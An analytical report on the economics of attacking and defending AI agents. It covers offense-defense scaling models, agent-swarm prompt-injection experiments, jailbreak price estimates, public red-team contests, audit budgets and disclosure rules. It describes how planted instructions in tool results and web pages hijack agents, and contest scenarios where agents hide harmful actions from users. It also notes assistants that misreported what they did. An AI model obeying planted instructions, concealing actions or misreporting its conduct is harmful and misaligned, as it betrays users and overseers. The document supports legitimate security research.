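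Anderson considered three ways out for Brian. First, perhaps only one bug in a hundred affects security, but Paddy would then need about 100 helpers, who together would still do only a hundredth of Brian's testing. Second, a single fix might remove many bugs at once, as a new compiler can do for some kinds of memory error. Third, the designers could make the security-critical part of the system, such as a program that holds payments to new accounts, small enough for testers to find every bug in it.

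Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens when both sides invest more. In their model of software flaws, a system has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, each at random. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender hasn't found, so as long as neither side has found everything, the average number of usable flaws is

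A × (N - D) / N

Suppose there are 1,000 flaws to find and both sides put in the same effort. If each side finds 100, the attacker has 90 usable flaws that the defender missed. If each finds 500, the attacker has 250. If each finds 900, the attacker is back to 90, and if both find all 1,000, the attacker has none. More effort helps the attacker at first, because the two sides mostly find different flaws, and helps the defender later, because there are few flaws left to miss. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling and compare it to a border wall, which is worth far more than twice as much when complete as when half built.

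Garfinkel and Dafoe list conditions that together are enough to produce this pattern. Among them are that the defender can block an attack completely at any one point and can eventually cover every point. In missile defense, covering every point is probably impossible. If interceptors hit with probability P, the defender fires D of them at A missiles, and a missile that gets through hits its target with probability Q, the expected number of hits is

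Q × A × (1 - P)^(D/A)

When the attacker doubles its missiles and the defender doubles its interceptors, D/A stays the same and the number of hits doubles. With one interceptor per missile, P = 90% and Q = 100%, ten missiles cause one hit and a hundred cause ten. More investment on both sides helps the attacker at every level. The comparison is worrying for hardened models because training also tends to stop most attacks of a given kind, but not all.

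### A toy model

A simple calculation shows how much these differences matter. Suppose the invoice assistant has V weaknesses. Its maker runs n searches, each of which turns up one of them at random, and fixes whatever it finds. Any particular weakness escapes all n searches with probability of about e^(-n/V), so the share that the maker has fixed is

s = 1 - e^(-n/V)

The attacker makes a finds, also at random, and fails only if the maker has already fixed every one of them. The attacker's chance of holding at least one that still works is therefore

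1 - s^a

If the maker can repair only 90% of the weaknesses it finds, s is 0.9 times as large. In every case below, the defender searches 100 times as much as the attacker.

| Weaknesses | Share the maker can fix | Defender's searches | Attacker's finds | Weaknesses still open | Attacker's chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | all | 100 | 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 1,000 | all | 1,000 | 10 | 37% | 99% |
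| 1,000 | all | 3,000 | 30 | 5% | 78% |
| 1,000 | all | 10,000 | 100 | 0.005% | 0.5% |
| 1,000,000 | all | 10,000 | 100 | 99% | nearly 100% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 10,000 | 100 | 10% | nearly 100% |

With 1,000 fixable weaknesses, the attacker's chance rises from 90% to 99% and then falls sharply. If searches became ten times cheaper and both sides kept the same budgets, a maker who could afford 1,000 searches could afford 10,000. The attacker's chance would fall from 99% to 0.5%, even though the attacker also searched ten times as much.

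With a million weaknesses and the same budgets, the maker's searching barely lowers the attacker's chance. The maker is in the same position as Brian, who also found 10,000 flaws out of a million. The maker would need ten million searches to get the attacker's chance back down to 0.5%.

If the maker can't fix a tenth of the weaknesses, that is just as bad, and more searching doesn't help. To keep an attacker who finds 100 weaknesses below a 5% chance of success, the maker could leave open no more than about one weakness in 2,000.

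The model assumes that the two sides' finds are unrelated. Lohn's thought experiment shows why that matters. Suppose a defender has found a million techniques or vulnerabilities and an attacker has found a thousand. If both drew at random from a large pool, the attacker probably has something the defender missed. But if the better searcher finds everything the weaker one does, the attacker has nothing the defender missed. Garfinkel and Dafoe likewise found that overlap favors the defender, and suggested that automated tools' finds might overlap more than people's do. However, the overlap has to be almost complete to stop an attacker. If the maker had already fixed 99% of the kinds of weakness an attacker finds, an attacker with 100 finds would still succeed 63% of the time.

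*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) uses a game-theoretic model in which the attacker's effort is not fixed. The attacker sees what the defender has invested, then decides how hard to search. In this model, a defender can win by making the search unprofitable, without closing every weakness.

### When some flaws are harder to find than others

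Another simplification is to treat every weakness as equally easy to find, when in practice testers find the easy ones first. Anderson's *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* uses a model in which, after t hours of testing and fixing, the chance of finding a flaw in the next hour is roughly K/t, where K depends on how good the code was to begin with.

In this model, neither side gains when searching gets easier for both. Suppose a new tool makes every flaw ten times easier to find. An hour of the attacker's time now does the work of ten. But if the defender has done all its testing with the same tool, its t hours also do the work of ten times as many, so the two effects cancel and the attacker's chance per hour is still K/t. If both sides then also put in ten times as many hours, the attacker makes ten times as many attempts, each with a tenth of the chance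 of success, and expects to find as many flaws as before.

*A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) reaches a similar result by a different method. When AI speeds up attack and defense by the same factor, the usual number of open flaws doesn't change. Yearly break-ins could still quadruple, however, if attackers exploit each open flaw four times as fast. The balance also fails if repairs don't speed up along with discovery, as *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) and *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) both warn.

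Anderson didn't think real systems were evenly matched. He listed factors that tip the balance, and several apply to agents. New features bring new flaws, and hostile testers find more flaws than testers paid by the vendor. When a better attack tool comes out, all of the defender's past tests will have been done with worse ones, so the attacker has an advantage until the defender repeats those tests with the new tool.

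### Which case do agents resemble?

The ordinary software around an agent can resemble the case with 1,000 fixable weaknesses, especially if its makers keep the important parts small. If a program pays only accounts on an approved list, a programmer can examine every way of adding an account to that list and close the ones that shouldn't exist. Cheaper search should eventually help the defender of this kind of software.

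When both sides search for weaknesses in the model, who gains depends on what counts as one weakness. If every wording of an attack counts separately, there are too many to search, since a 100-word email drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10^400 possible versions, most of them nonsense. If each technique counts once, there are few enough to try them all, since AutoPI lists only 132. But finding a technique doesn't let the developer eliminate it, because retraining usually only makes it work less often.

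The model therefore most resembles the case in which the maker can fix only 90% of the weaknesses. Gavish (2026), of Google's security team, makes much the same point in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writing that prompt injection isn't a problem a company solves and then moves on from. The 90% is illustrative, and the real share varies by task. In the SecPO tests, 73 of 80 scenarios withstood 800 attempts each, so training can protect some tasks against a fairly persistent attacker.

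Majumdar and Chavan work out exactly what a defender would need for complete protection. Testing has to keep some minimum chance of finding each remaining attack, every repair has to work, and later updates must not undo earlier repairs. If there are N possible attacks and each has at least a chance ε of discovery per round of testing, the probability that any is still open after t rounds is at most

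N × (1 - ε)^t

If there are 1,000 possible attacks and a defender has a 1% chance of finding each one in any given round, 991 rounds are enough for 95% confidence that none is left. This assumes that every attack found is fixed for good, but retraining a model doesn't guarantee that a repair will be complete or will last.

New weaknesses also keep appearing as developers give agents more tools and let them read longer texts. Majumdar and Chavan show that a defender facing an endlessly growing list of attacks can eventually block each one without ever having all of them blocked at once. If the defender blocks one attack a day, for example, attack 500 is blocked from day 500 onward, but attack 501 is still open that day.

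### Google DeepMind's agent swarms

In November 2026, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested what happens when attacker and defender both improve (*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*). They built 100 scenarios in which an agent working on a user's task reads a tool result that the attacker can alter. In one, the user wants to book a tutoring session, and the attacker wants the agent to record a set of blood pressure and heart rate readings. An attack succeeds only if the agent calls the tool the attacker intended, with almost exactly the intended details.

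The attacker is a swarm of 16 agents in eight teams of two. Each team starts with a different strategy from a library of past successes. The agents write attacks, try them on the target, and then see a score and what the target did. They share notes on a whiteboard and can look up the best attacks so far. Each agent gets 20 attempts, so the swarm has up to 320 per scenario. At the 2 cents per run assumed earlier, running the target would cost at most $6.40 per scenario, not including the cost of the 16 agents.

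The table shows the share of scenarios in which the defender held out. All but the last column count only the first 150 attempts.

| Defender | Attacked by Gemini 3.6 Flash | By Gemini 3.7 Flash | By Gemini 3.8 Flash | By Gemini 4 Argon | By Gemini 4 Argon, all 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 13% | 11% | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79% | 82% | 70% | 31% | 6% |
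| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 77% | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 100% | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 9% | 9% | 7% | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 8% | 7% | 7% | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 6% | 7% | 3% | 1% | 1% |

Gemini 4 Argon resisted every attack by the three weaker Gemini models but only 87% of its own. With the full 320 attempts instead of 150, that figure fell to 66%. If attempts were independent and equally likely to work in every scenario, breaking 13 scenarios in 150 attempts would imply about 26 in 320, but the swarm broke 34. Some of that difference could be chance, but it suggests that the agents were learning as they went.

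When the same Gemini model played both sides, resistance was 17% for 3.6 Flash, 82% for 3.7 Flash, 73% for 3.8 Flash and 87% for Argon. On this evidence, defense gained a lot between 3.6 and 3.7. With only 100 scenarios, the later differences are too small to show a clear trend. Argon is still far from the toy model's 0.5%, since an attacker of equal ability broke a third of the scenarios.

These figures don't estimate the risk to real users. The attack goals were harmless, so a model couldn't use its security knowledge to recognise an action as dangerous. Kurakin and colleagues chose these goals to test whether a model ignores planted instructions in general, and they point out that harmless steps can add up to a harmful one. They also switched off the Gemini models' outer defenses and safety filters. In another test, they left the defenses on and used malicious goals from AgentDojo. A swarm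 running on GLM-5.3 broke 6 of 80 scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash within 25 attempts, compared with 2 for an existing open-source attacker.

Other choices may have made the attacker look weaker than it was. In the main tests, the swarm's library didn't grow, though real attackers would presumably keep a record of what worked. When Argon attacked 3.8 Flash with a library that started and stayed empty, the target resisted in 35% of scenarios. When the swarm could add each success to the library and use it in later scenarios, resistance fell to 5%.

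An older and larger study of jailbreaks, *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025), also found that the attacker's ability matters. It tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target models. Success depended mainly on the gap between the two models' scores on a general knowledge and reasoning test. Attackers did well when they were at least as capable as the target, but their success fell sharply when the target was more capable. If only this gap mattered, equal improvement on both sides would change little.

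But capability alone evidently doesn't protect a model against injection. Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash do well on standard tests of ability, yet attacks on all three succeeded in more than 90% of scenarios, even when the attacker was Gemini 3.6 Flash. The later Gemini models probably did better because Google trained them specifically to resist injection. Panfilov and colleagues also found that a few early Llama models, which had probably received heavy safety training, were harder to jailbreak than their general ability would predict.

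It is less clear whether such training can keep up. Panfilov and colleagues cite earlier work by Howe and colleagues, who concluded that attackers gained more from extra computing power than defenders gained by using it for adversarial training.

### What the defender can do that the attacker can't

Developers can always read their own model's written reasoning and can hide it from outsiders, so the same search budget finds more weaknesses for them. In the swarm tests, Gemini 3.8 Flash broke none of Argon's scenarios when it couldn't see Argon's reasoning, and 8% when it could. Against a copy of itself, it broke 27% without the reasoning and 39% with it. Access to the model's weights seems to help less. Kurakin and colleagues cite a finding by Hofer and colleagues that attacks calculated directly from the weights were less effective on larger and newer models.

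A developer can also finish its search before the attacker starts. Attackers have to wait for a new version of the invoice assistant to be released, and by then the developer may have spent months attacking it and fixing the flaws it found. Fabian (2026), who runs Google's internal attack teams, argues in *The Evolving Role of the Red Team* that defenders know their own systems and can use every new tool on them first. That is true of Google, but a small company that builds an assistant on someone else's model gets the new tools on the same day as everyone else, including attackers.

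Defenders' largest advantage is probably that they control the setting. Lohn points out that defenders decide what connects to what, and that an attacker has to get past every layer in a single attack. For the invoice assistant, the layers are the spam filter, the model and the payment program. The defender can make one of them very strong even if attackers are first to find the weaknesses in the others.

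Defenders can also share what they learn, for example through a security provider that serves many firms. Attackers who share their tools risk alerting their targets.

This sharing is incomplete because people who find flaws don't always report them. Anderson gives the example of an American intelligence agency that discovers a flaw in Windows. Reporting it would protect 250 million Americans, but keeping quiet would let the agency spy on 500 million Europeans and Japanese. In the toy model, only searches that lead to a repair count toward n.

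### What the attacker can do that the defender can't

The attacker moves last, because a developer is committed to a released model until the next version, while attackers can keep working on it with whatever tools appear in the meantime. A developer that tested its Gemini 3.8 Flash agent with 3.8 Flash as the attacker would have seen it resist in 73% of scenarios. Once Argon became available as an attacker, the same agent would have resisted in only 34%.

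The attacker also chooses the target. Suppose 1,000 companies sell different assistants, and a given search has a 1% chance of breaking each one. Any single company is fairly safe, but a thief who tries them all can expect to break about ten. This is why two common but seemingly conflicting claims about security are both true: each attack has to get past every defense in its way, but the attacker can try many times, in many places, and needs to succeed only once. Lohn adds that attackers also choose their moment and their goal, while the defender has to protect everything all the time.

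Attackers also don't need anyone's permission, while defenders must make sure a repair doesn't break the product. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded airlines and disrupted businesses around the world. An attack agent can still make money if it fails nine times out of ten, but a repair agent that breaks the payment system one time in ten is useless. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly argues that without standard ways to check the quality of AI tools, defenders find it hard to use them where reliability is essential, a problem attackers don't have.

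Fabian expects ransomware gangs to adopt agents eagerly, since they care about volume and can tolerate mistakes. Attackers with one valuable target are more hesitant, because a clumsy agent might reveal tools or access that took a lot of time and money to acquire.

For the invoice assistant, the defender's control of the setting probably outweighs the attacker's advantages, because a thief who chooses the time, the target and the best available model still can't get a payment sent to an unlisted account. An agent that has to act on whatever it reads, such as one that browses the web and writes code, has fewer firm limits, so its safety depends more on the model, where the attacker's advantages matter more.

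### Who gets the strongest model first?

The swarm results suggest that whichever side gets a more capable model first gains a large advantage. An agent running on Gemini 3.8 Flash loses more than half of its resistance if attackers move to Argon before it does. If its developer moves it to Argon first, attackers still using 3.8 Flash break almost nothing.

The developers of the best models have a head start by default, because they can use a model internally before releasing it. They can also withhold their best attackers, as OpenAI does with GPT-Red. Even after a release, outsiders have more limited access than the developer. Kurakin and colleagues ran Argon without its safety filters, which a criminal with an ordinary account probably couldn't do.

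But most defenders are not frontier developers. In *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025) expected AI to favor attackers in the short term, and recommended giving defenders earlier or better access than everyone else to shift the balance. Zhuo and colleagues argue that defenders also need attack agents of their own, because defensive tools that look for flaws are bad at predicting which flaws attackers will use. The *International AI Safety Report* also treats the balance as depending partly on who gets access to which models.

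Anyone who gives defenders early access has to decide who counts as a defender. Google can easily include its own security staff, but it is harder to include the small company that makes the invoice assistant, or a volunteer who maintains a free program the assistant relies on. Every extra organisation with access also makes a leak more likely.

The head start may be short. In August 2026, Fabian expected open-weight models to match that month's frontier models in cyber ability within 6 to 12 months. Attackers can then train away the models' refusals, as Panfilov and colleagues did with 22 open models to use them as attackers.

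Today's open models can already sometimes break Argon, the best defender in the swarm tests. In a separate set of runs with 150 attempts per scenario, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 each broke about 3% of the scenarios Argon defended, and Gemini 3.8 Flash broke about 1%. Argon had broken 13% when attacking itself. The five attackers' results roughly followed their scores on ExploitBench, which tests how well models exploit flaws in ordinary software. Argon scored 87% on it, and GLM-5.3, the best of the open models, scored 54%. If that pattern holds, developers could use such scores to tell when a new open model is about to make their agents less safe.

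The value of a 6-to-12-month lead depends on what the developer can repair in that time. Suppose its agent has 1,000 weaknesses. If training can fix all of them, the lead might be long enough to run the 10,000 searches that would almost eliminate them. But if training can't fix 100 of them, those will still be open when attackers catch up, and the developer would do better to spend part of the lead limiting what the agent can do.

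The benefit is also limited to customers whose assistants run on the improved model. A firm whose assistant runs on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash gains nothing from Argon's resistance. When DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had no outer defenses, Gemini 3.6 Flash, a much weaker attacker than Argon, successfully attacked it in 94% of the swarm scenarios.

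## Can outsiders now afford to audit agents?

A charity or a journalist can afford a search that costs a few dollars as easily as a thief can. Several outside groups have now tested models they don't make or sell, and have named those models in their published results. A full audit of a product like the invoice assistant still costs much more than these tests, and testers who find a flaw may have no safe way to report it.

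### FAR.AI's price list

In July 2026, the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI published *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026), which estimates the cost of jailbreaking four leading models. The researchers started with 67 techniques, most of them adapted from public sources. Software combined these at random into 1,000 candidate jailbreaks, and an experienced tester assembled another 500 by hand.

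The team looked for universal jailbreaks, which work on at least three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. The five fields were chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Trying every candidate on all 360 requests would have cost too much, so each one first had to work on half of a sample of eight requests in a field, then on half of 24 new ones. Only candidates that passed both tests were tried on the field's full set of 72.

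| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Among 500 expert candidates | Spending per jailbreak found (random search) | Estimated cost of finding the first one in a given field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | $102 to $206 (none found in biology) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | $307 to $581 (none found in biology) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found | more than $14,200 |
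| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found | more than $14,200 |

Expertise made a large difference. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's candidates worked, compared with about 6% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46% and 2%.

### How FAR.AI calculates the price

The $58 and $278 are averages, which Timm and colleagues calculated by dividing their spending on each model by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. In total, the random search cost about $3,700 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini.

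An attacker needs only one jailbreak, so the team also estimated the cost of finding the first. They imagined an attacker who picks candidates in random order and tries each on eight requests. If a candidate works on at least half, the attacker tests it on up to 103 requests in total to make sure it is reliable, and stops at the first one that passes. The expected cost is

c × (8 + s × 95) × (n / W) × R

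- c is the price of one attempt.
- s is the share of candidates that pass the eight-request check, so the expression in the first brackets is the average number of attempts per candidate.
- n is the number of candidates, and W is the number expected to pass both checks.
- R corrects for repetition. It is 1 if the working jailbreaks are all different and rises if they are variations on a few ideas.

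Suppose an attempt costs 5 cents, one candidate in ten passes the first check, and one in 100 passes both. If R is 1.5, the expected cost is $0.05 × 17.5 × 100 × 1.5, or about $131. Without the quick first check, the estimated cost for Grok rises from $102–$206 to $719–$954.

If no candidate works, W is zero and the formula gives an infinite price. In that case, Timm and colleagues set W to 3, using the same 3/n rule that testers use for clean results. If three candidates in 1,000 work, an attacker tries 333 on average to find one, and the team puts the cost at $14,200.

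That figure is a lower bound on the average cost, so a lucky attacker could pay much less. At the same success rate, an attacker has a 26% chance of finding a working candidate among the first 100. The bound also depends on how many candidates the auditor tests. If 10,000 had failed instead of 1,000, the same calculation would have given about $142,000 for the same model.

The attacks were also fairly weak, because every candidate was fixed in advance and none changed in response to a refusal. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* reports that FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, said the test was deliberately not the hardest possible. GPT-5.6 Sol withstood it, but *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) mentions another universal jailbreak that got the same model to help with cyberattacks.

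Outside auditors can overstate their results too. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), claims that a $58 attack drew harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every field tested. But the technical report found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology, even with the expert's candidate jailbreaks.

For the invoice assistant, the main limitation is that FAR.AI tested jailbreaks, with software that sent requests straight to each model and no tools, mailbox or honest user involved. A model can do well on that test and still be easy to hijack. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted all 1,500 of FAR.AI's candidate jailbreaks, but attacks on it succeeded in 33.3% of cases in PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, which tests agents on office work containing planted instructions.

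### Public contests

The largest public tests of hijacking are contests run by the security company Gray Swan. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an early one, held in March and April 2025, which covered 22 models and allowed both jailbreaks and injections. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later one, limited to indirect injection, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Contestants had to make the agent do something harmful, such as marking an urgent email as read. In most scenarios, they also had to hide this from the user by keeping any sign of it out of the agent's final reply.

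Contestants succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but contestants broke 13 of the 37 scored scenarios at least once against Opus and all 37 against Gemini. They could see the whole conversation and knew which action to aim for, so a criminal writing to a stranger's assistant would probably do worse.

The prizes totalled $40,000, or $4.63 per successful attack and $86 per contestant. A specialist would charge far more than $86 for three weeks' work. The contest was cheap for its sponsors because many people took part for fun, for practice or for a small chance of winning.

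That supply of labor may be running short. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that the company's October 2026 contest offered $300,000, 7.5 times as much. The best performer on the original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne, but Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that attacking agents takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot did, so fewer people are able and willing to do it.

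The October contest was also closer to real use. Contestants attacked production agent harnesses, the software that turns a model into a working product, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The report is by the model developer Reflection, one of the contest's sponsors.

### Tests of live products, and tests by vendors

Some outsiders, like the researchers who sent a two-cent transfer to a Bunq customer, have tested products that people already use. Search Engine World's *Hidden Prompt Injection vs. Twelve AI Assistants* tested twelve consumer assistants by giving them a link to a web page with hidden instructions. One obeyed the instructions, and three warned the user. The testers relied on their own server logs to see what each assistant had done, because assistants had misreported their behavior in two earlier tests.

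A web page and a server log cost next to nothing, so almost anyone could repeat this test. But a small test that uses one planted page and never adapts it is weak evidence that the other eleven assistants are safe.

The browser maker Brave reports in *Indirect Prompt Injection remains a fundamental security challenge for AI* that its injections worked on two other companies' products, Mozilla's Tabstack and a writing tool called Cotypist. Tabstack fetches web pages, while Cotypist can run on the user's computer and read local documents. Running the model locally keeps data away from a cloud provider, but Brave's examples show that a document can still hijack the model.

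Other tests compare many models under the same conditions. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) describes an adaptive method that was drawn from a study of 14 models and isolates one variable at a time. PromptArmor's ranking covers 22 models, including recent ones. Attacks succeeded 2.4% of the time against Gemini 4 Carbon, 7.6% against GPT-6 Astra, 10.0% against Claude Fable 5.2 and 91.4% against Grok 4.5.

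Dreadnode, the security company behind the Crucible challenge site, has automated much of the tester's job. In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026), Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers describe an agent that takes a goal in plain English, chooses from more than 45 attacks, runs them and writes up the findings. In their example, it tested Meta's Llama Scout with no human-written code, and about 85% of the attacks succeeded. They say this kind of work takes hours instead of weeks. The example consists of jailbreaks of an older open model, so it is weak evidence of how long testing a hardened agent would take.

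Most of these testers had a stake in the outcome, or took money from someone who did.

| Test | Who ran or paid for it | Possible interest in the result |
|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI's leaderboard | FAR.AI, a nonprofit | Tests models for many developers before release, and campaigns for better access for testers |
| Gray Swan's injection contest | The UK's AI Security Institute and leading AI developers | Developers' staff co-wrote the paper, and Gray Swan helps developers test their models |
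| PromptArmor's ranking | PromptArmor | Offers services for managing AI risk |
| Dheekonda and colleagues' assessment | Dreadnode | Makes the testing tool |
| Brave's tests | Brave | Competes with Mozilla |
| Search Engine World's test | Search Engine World | Writes for marketers, who would like to know whether they can influence AI summaries |

A tester's stake in a result doesn't make the result wrong. Eleven of the contest paper's authors worked for Meta, yet Meta's model was not among the most robust. Contestants also saw the models under random names, which made it harder to favor one. Results are more credible, too, when testers with different interests agree. Grok 4.5 came last in FAR.AI's test and in PromptArmor's, and F5's *capability is closing the open closed gap security is not* (2026), from another security vendor, also placed it at the bottom in August.

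Vendors have a reason to publish frightening numbers, and sponsors can influence what gets tested. A buyer should give more weight to a test that others can repeat.

### What an audit costs

Software for running attacks is often free. Dheekonda and colleagues compare their agent, which is built on an open-source toolkit, with Microsoft's PyRIT, NVIDIA's Garak and Promptfoo. With those three, the tester has to configure the attacks, interpret the output and pay for the model calls.

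An auditor also has to work out what a thief would want from the particular assistant, get access to a realistic copy, judge which results matter, report them, and test again after the repair. Much of this work still depended on people in FAR.AI's project. Five of its staff labelled 600 responses by hand to check the automated grader, and found that it missed about 24% of the real jailbreaks. Two outside companies supplied experts to review half of the harmful requests.

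Auditing the invoice assistant takes less grading but more preparation, because the auditor has to reproduce the mailbox, the payment software and the approval rules. The illustrative budget below uses the run counts and price of 2 cents per run from the earlier estimates for testing 34 techniques on one workflow, and assumes an expert costs $150 an hour.

| Part of the audit | Assumption | Cost |
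|---|---|---|
| Attack runs | 34 techniques, 5,990 runs each | $4,100 |
| Access to the product | subscription, test mailbox and dummy accounts | $500 |
| Planning, adapting attacks and reading results | 80 hours | $12,000 |
| Reporting flaws and checking repairs | 20 hours | $3,000 |
| Retests after three updates | 34 techniques, 299 runs each, plus 10 hours per update | $5,100 |
| Total | | $24,700 |

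The runs, including those in the retests, account for only about $4,700 of the total. If model calls became ten times cheaper, the audit would still cost about $20,500. Halving the expert's 130 hours would save much more: $9,750. Tools that take over planning and reporting, as Dreadnode's agent is meant to, could therefore lower the cost of an audit more than cheaper models would.

A university or a well-funded charity can afford $24,700 to audit a widely used product, but the firm with the printer bill can't. It would also make little sense for each of the assistant's customers to pay separately for the same audit. They could share the cost, or the company that makes the assistant could pay an auditor and let the auditor publish the results.

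Another way to pay for outside testing is a bug bounty, which rewards only testers who find something. Ticong (2026), in *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties*, reports that OpenAI raised its top reward to nearly $172,000 for exceptional critical flaws and planned a security sprint with outside researchers. Such a bounty attracts skilled people, but a tester who spends 130 hours and finds nothing earns no money, even though that result is useful evidence that the product is secure.

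### Obstacles for testers

A tester with enough money may still lack permission. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that trying to get harmful output from a model violates developers' usage policies. Security researchers often rely on a safe harbor, a company's promise not to take action against people who look for flaws in good faith. But many companies leave jailbreaks out of their standard security programs, so the promise may not cover them. A provider also can't easily tell an auditor's account from a criminal's, so it may close both.

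In August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers with concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks. Both ran bounty programs for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers had to be accepted into the programs and sign a nondisclosure agreement. Anthropic's terms barred participants from disclosing even resolved flaws without its consent. Such testing is useful to the developer, but it isn't an independent audit because the tester can't publish the results without permission.

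The agreements also make it unclear whether a researcher may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness. Attacks that break a strong model often work on other models too. When Dziemian and colleagues reran the attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5, 44% to 81% of them worked on each of the other models. If a tester can report only to Anthropic, a dozen weaker models may remain vulnerable.

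Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta either had no disclosure program or excluded jailbreaks from it. Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to the address SpaceXAI (then xAI) gave for model problems and received only an automated reply, although his evidence included step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon.

Developers have reasons to be wary. Google has said that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work by people in several disciplines, which makes a disclosure program a poor fit. A developer flooded with false reports, as cURL was, might reasonably want to limit who can submit reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that a company may also prefer not to acknowledge a report because recording a flaw without fixing it creates evidence that a victim could later use in court.

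Anthropic has tried a more open approach for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5. Anyone can submit one without signing a nondisclosure agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish the findings after agreeing on the timing. Anthropic doesn't pay for reports. It launched the program after the US government had reportedly forced it to suspend access to the model.

Auditing an agent may be easier than jailbreaking a model, because the auditor doesn't have to ask for anything forbidden. To test the invoice assistant, they can plant an email that requests a one-cent payment between two accounts they own. If a hijacked agent leaks a customer's files, the flaw may also count as an ordinary data theft vulnerability, which even companies that exclude jailbreaks usually cover. But sending the payment email to a real firm could move someone else's money, so the auditor needs either a test copy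 of the agent or the firm's permission.

The safeguards that hinder criminals can also obstruct auditors, pushing them to use weaker models or to break a safeguard before they can start work. Timm and colleagues wanted several models to rate their test requests, but proprietary models frequently refused, so they used open ones. They wrote many of the requests with a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

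Outside auditors often have no access to the strongest attackers. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red private, so an auditor who finds nothing with public tools can't tell whether GPT-Red would have succeeded. Gray Swan runs private tests for developers, in which vetted participants sign nondisclosure agreements and sometimes attack models without their usual safeguards.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that developers accept reports all year, publish their grading criteria, and let researchers describe their findings in general terms once the developer has fixed the flaw or a set period has passed. Later, an independent clearinghouse could receive reports, warn every affected company at once, and publish how long each one took to fix its model. The CERT Coordination Center has done similar work for ordinary software since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI,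 a tool that sends reports about AI systems into the same process.

The proposal would help FAR.AI, which Gleave leads, but the argument for it doesn't depend on that. With a clearinghouse, someone who found a transferable attack could notify all the main developers with one report. The clearinghouse would need enough staff to check reports, and it couldn't force anyone to act on them.

### Should researchers release their attack tools?

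Public tools would solve part of the access problem. The small company that makes the invoice assistant can't build its own GPT-Red, and testing with a weak attacker could give it false confidence. Other researchers also need the tools to reproduce published success rates, which are hard to distinguish from marketing if nobody else can check them.

Criminals can download the same tools, and how much harm this adds depends on what they could already do. FAR.AI built most of its jailbreaks from ideas in papers, code repositories and forums, and said in its announcement that a person could find the building blocks of some of them with about fifteen minutes of searching. Publishing a list of such ideas therefore helps a skilled attacker little. A finished program that combines, tests and improves them saves even a skilled attacker days of work, and gives an unskilled one a tool they might never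 have managed to build.

The exact wording of an attack stops working sooner than the idea behind it. Timm and colleagues expected verbatim public jailbreaks to work poorly because developers patch the ones that circulate widely, so they rewrote the jailbreaks. A collection of old attacks may therefore be fairly safe to publish when the target is a hosted model that its developer keeps up to date, but it stays dangerous longer for firms that run an old open model themselves.

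How well an attack transfers also depends on which model it has beaten. In the contest data, attacks that broke Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on many other models, while none of those that broke Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. Because of this difference, the organisers limited their public release to the testing software and 95 attacks that had succeeded against Qwen but failed against every closed model. Each developer received the attacks on its own models and on open ones, and the British and American government institutes received everything.

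This protects the strongest models best. If a firm's invoice assistant runs on that version of Qwen, the firm gained nothing from the attacks' failure against Claude, and criminals can now download 95 texts that have hijacked the model it uses. The firm can also test its assistant with those texts, but only if it knows about them.

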